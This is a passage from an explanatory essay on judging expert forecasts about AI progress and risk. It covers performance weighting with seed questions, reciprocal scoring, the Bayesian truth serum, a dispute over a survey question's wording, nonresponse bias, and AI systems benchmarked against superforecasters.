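*D* = 2*M* × (sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*))

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have an error at least as large as the one observed. Suppose an expert forecasts ten benchmark results, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of them fall in the four intervals. The expert scores 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions. Another expert, who underestimates AI progress and has counts of 0, 2, 5 and 3, scores only 0.04.

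An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score, which is higher when an expert's probability is more concentrated. If the unknown is a percentage, a range of 5% to 10% is much more informative than one of 3% to 90%.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Calibration usually affects the weight far more, because it can differ between experts by several powers of ten, while information typically differs by a factor of about three. Experts therefore can't make up for bad calibration by sounding precise.

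Suppose two experts give ranges for the date of some AI milestone. Expert A's forecast implies a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2030, and expert B's implies 60%.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 20% |
| B | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 60% |

The pooled forecast is

0.91 × 20% + 0.09 × 60% ≈ 24%

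With equal weights it would be 40%. B's ranges were more informative, but the truth fell outside them too often.

Finally, the analyst sets a cut-off, and experts whose calibration is below it get no weight. A cut-off of 0.05 would exclude B and lower the pooled forecast to 20%. Analysts usually choose whichever cut-off gives the pooled forecast the best score on the seed questions. In 13 of 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, this left a single expert with all the weight.

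### How well the weights work in other fields

In one of these studies, nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species had done in the Great Lakes. All were well qualified, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about two billionths. The equally weighted forecast scored 0.04. The performance-weighted forecast, which used only two of the nine experts, scored 0.93, but that score is inflated because it comes from the same questions that set the weights.

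A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the pooled forecast. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports this test for 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated on average, but much more informative.

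They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, so that each simulated expert had a random mix of the panel's answers. If the differences had been luck, the real panels would have looked like the shuffled ones. Most did not, although the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

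This is good evidence that some experts are reliably better than others, though much of it comes from Cooke, who invented the method. The size of the benefit also depends on what people want from the forecast. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, but combining their full ranges with equal weights reduced this to about 1.13 times. Organisers of AI surveys could therefore get much of the benefit without seed questions by asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights.

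To combine experts' ranges, analysts should average the probabilities rather than the dates. If one expert is 90% sure that a milestone will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2060 and 2070, averaging their dates gives a range of about 2044 to 2051, to which each expert gives at most a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities. Adamczewski preferred the median probability, but Colson and Cooke cite research in which medians worked well only when experts were well calibrated and independent, and nobody has shown that AI researchers are either.

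The scores can also mislead when the differences are small. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two imaginary experts who give identical ranges on ten questions and differ only on four medians. The expert who gets those four medians exactly right has a calibration score of 0.39, while the other scores 0.83, because the model counts how often the truth falls in each interval and ignores how close the medians were. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for longer studies and warn against reading much into differences between good scores.

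AI benchmarks are particularly awkward seed questions because one improvement in language models can raise many scores at once. When progress is fast, optimists will also get more weight.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the main questions. Researchers have rarely tested this assumption directly, even in other fields. They later obtained the true answers to the main questions in only two of 45 early studies. The evidence for performance weights therefore comes almost entirely from testing whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others in the same study.

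Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are forecasts on the same subject as the main question, in exactly the same format. They see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to carry over to another. In a couple of studies, people who were better at judging single quantities were, if anything, worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

Benchmark questions are reasonable seed questions for weighting experts' forecasts of next year's benchmarks, but extinction questions differ from them in subject, timescale and format. Cooke's method is also designed for quantities such as dates and prices, and analysts have rarely used it for the probabilities of yes-or-no events. A forecaster may have predicted benchmark scores well by expecting fast progress, but that accuracy is little evidence of whether people will be able to control the resulting AI. In the 2022 tournament, short-run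 accuracy had almost no correlation with views on extinction.

Takeoff is a slightly better case, because forecasters can predict some of the things that affect it, such as how much faster programmers will work next year or how much computing power companies will devote to experiments. If someone forecasts these well, their views on those parts of the question would deserve extra weight, but they might still not understand whether each improvement in AI will make the next one easier.

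A forecaster's record on other subjects justifies only a mild adjustment to their weight. Some good habits may apply to every subject, and someone whose 90% ranges keep missing the truth is probably overconfident about extinction too. But misplaced weights can make the pooled forecast less accurate. If A and B were equally skilled and their errors were unrelated, pooling them equally would halve the variance of the error. Weights of 0.91 and 0.09 would reduce it by only 17%, because they discard most of B's information.

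### Rewards without outcomes

Some researchers have tried to score forecasts against other people's forecasts when outcomes are missing. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divided forecasters into separate groups and rewarded each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and judge well, each person's best strategy is to try to work out the true answer.

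They tested this on questions that did resolve. Forecasters rewarded this way were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes, and both groups did better than people with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, skilled forecasters used the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19.

The method could also reward laziness. If three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match, they could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work. They would win in each case, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one person will work hard and believes that hard work leads everyone to the same answer.

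Forecasters can't easily believe that the other group is unbiased about AI extinction, since months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds. If a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1%, a reward for matching that median encourages them to say 1%. Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting people with strong records so that nobody expects the others to be biased, but nobody has such a record on extinction.

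The "Bayesian truth serum" tries to protect minority opinions. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then rewarding answers that are more common than the group predicted. In simplified form,

score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 30% of experts say the risk is above 10%, and the group had predicted that 20% would, each expert in that 30% scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. The rest score ln(70/80), or about −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone with an unusual view will then expect it to be more common than the group predicts, and so expect to score higher by reporting it honestly.

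Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the truth serum with lists of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which they had made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, which shows that the method can discourage false answers about what people know or believe. But it cannot detect when an honest expert is wrong.

### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

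Another approach is to settle the question by a later vote. In the first survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. In November 2025, the institute reported this as experts seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

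In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer titotal raised the objection with the institute, which by December 2 had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

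The distinction can matter a great deal. Let *P* be somebody's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share they expect to choose it otherwise. Their best forecast of the vote is

expected share = *P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*

The table shows what an answer of 23% could mean.

| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" otherwise | Probability of rapid progress |
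|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |

The published figure equals the probability in the first row, where the panel votes unanimously and correctly. It could also equal that probability if the two kinds of voting error cancelled out. Nobody can work backwards from the real answers, because the survey didn't ask for *a* and *b*. One superforecaster also admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, since the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages.

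The institute chose this wording because it wanted answers it could eventually score and reward, and one of its researchers argued that a panel's judgement is more trustworthy than that of a single stubborn expert. The researcher also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on other evidence, which is fair, as this was one of 18 questions. But the question was badly designed for the many readers who wanted to know what experts believed about AI. titotal proposes asking people for their own probability, even though nobody can score it, and asking separately how the panel will vote.

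The vote may also be a poor guide to what has happened. Bouchard thought even the *slow* scenario was very ambitious because it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that some people believed AI had already reached that scenario. If informed people disagreed that much about AI in 2025, panelists may well disagree about AI in 2030 when they vote.

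### Who answers and who doesn't

No weighting scheme can recover the views of people who never answered. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2040. If 20% of that half answer a survey, but only 10% of the other researchers do, two thirds of the respondents will expect it by 2040. That result would be 17 percentage points too high, although the usual margin of error with 1,500 respondents would be only about 2 points. Inviting more people would shrink the margin of error but leave the result just as far off.

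Comparing response rates by country or seniority helps only if those characteristics are linked to opinions about AI. A better check is to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply, paying them if necessary, and see whether their answers differ. Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing questionnaires to large groups and hoping enough people respond, at least when the aim is to measure uncertainty. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings with a chosen panel. These methods produce more careful answers, but whoever chooses the panel can still affect the result.

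Some respondents also gain from particular answers. An AI company may raise money more easily if investors expect powerful AI soon, and a safety organisation may do so if donors expect danger. An academic whose methods are going out of fashion may prefer to think that progress will stall. Seed questions are unlikely to reveal these motives, because people have little reason to exaggerate about a benchmark when next month's result would show they were wrong, but they may still exaggerate in forecasts for 2040.

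Excluding everyone with a stake would remove many of the best-informed people. Company leaders have forecast recent progress fairly well, and they have some evidence that isn't public. It's more useful to report insiders and outsiders separately, with their interests stated, than to merge them into one average. Even then, the split between insiders and outsiders won't explain every difference. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

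### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could avoid some of these problems, since they answer every question and can build a record quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026 it published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes market questions from public forecasting websites. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

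The claim of parity means that the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed gap would appear 41% of the time. For the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were about 15%. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a noisy test can miss a real difference.

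Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human forecasts dated from July 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on later questions. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better. The institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

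Good Judgment also questioned whether the systems were making their own forecasts. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. The *Financial Times* found that an AI system forecast US interest rates about as well as the markets, but relied heavily on market-based figures. Good Judgment's forecasters did better. For example, they gave a 100% chance to a rate cut in September 2025, while markets gave it a little over 90%. That example is weak evidence, because a market figure of 92% would have a Brier score only 0.0064 worse.

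Good Judgment's objections cast doubt on the claim of equality, but AI systems are clearly useful forecasters on short-term questions. It is less certain that they can forecast AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, notes that ForecastBench doesn't cover the technical questions that matter most to AI risk. The best AI forecasters also gave a low probability to a Millennium Prize solution in 2026, as people did. AI systems learn from what people write, so one that agrees with an expert survey may only be repeating the experts' opinions. Developers also keep changing these systems, so a good record may belong to a version that no longer exists.

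### Rules for reading a survey

For testable questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, it makes sense to pool the forecasts and compare the result with a trend. Pooling made forecasts considerably more accurate in the 2022 tournament. Equal weights are a sensible default until people have answered at least 15 similar questions, preferably not all about the same few models. After that, people with better records can get more weight. Cooke's method can also treat a trend rule as one of the experts, with ranges based on the size of the rule's past errors. If the pooled forecast is far from the trend, as the panel's time horizon forecasts were in spring 2026, it is worth looking for the reason before preferring the pooled forecast.

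For partly testable questions, such as takeoff speed or the date of human-level AI, only the parts of a survey that can be checked deserve weight. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to collect them, which is to divide a risk into separate quantities and ask the same experts how AI of a given ability would change each one. The experts first practise giving probabilities, and superforecasters question their reasoning. Some of these quantities can later serve as seed questions for the others. A reader who still needs an overall date is better off calculating it from the parts and labelling any untested link between them as an assumption. A survey's headline date shouldn't count as another measurement, because nobody has shown skill at producing it.

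For questions that are untestable so far, such as extinction, it is better not to pool experts' and superforecasters' estimates at all, because the average depends on how many of each were surveyed and reflects neither group's view. In the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Averaging those medians by headcount would give about 2.3% in a survey with three experts for every superforecaster, but 1.0% in a survey with three superforecasters for every expert.

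Such a survey is still useful for showing how widely opinions range, which steps of an argument people dispute, and what evidence they say would change their minds. If it shows that two groups differ mainly over whether society would notice a dangerous system in time, for example, a government official can ask what their own country has in place to notice one.
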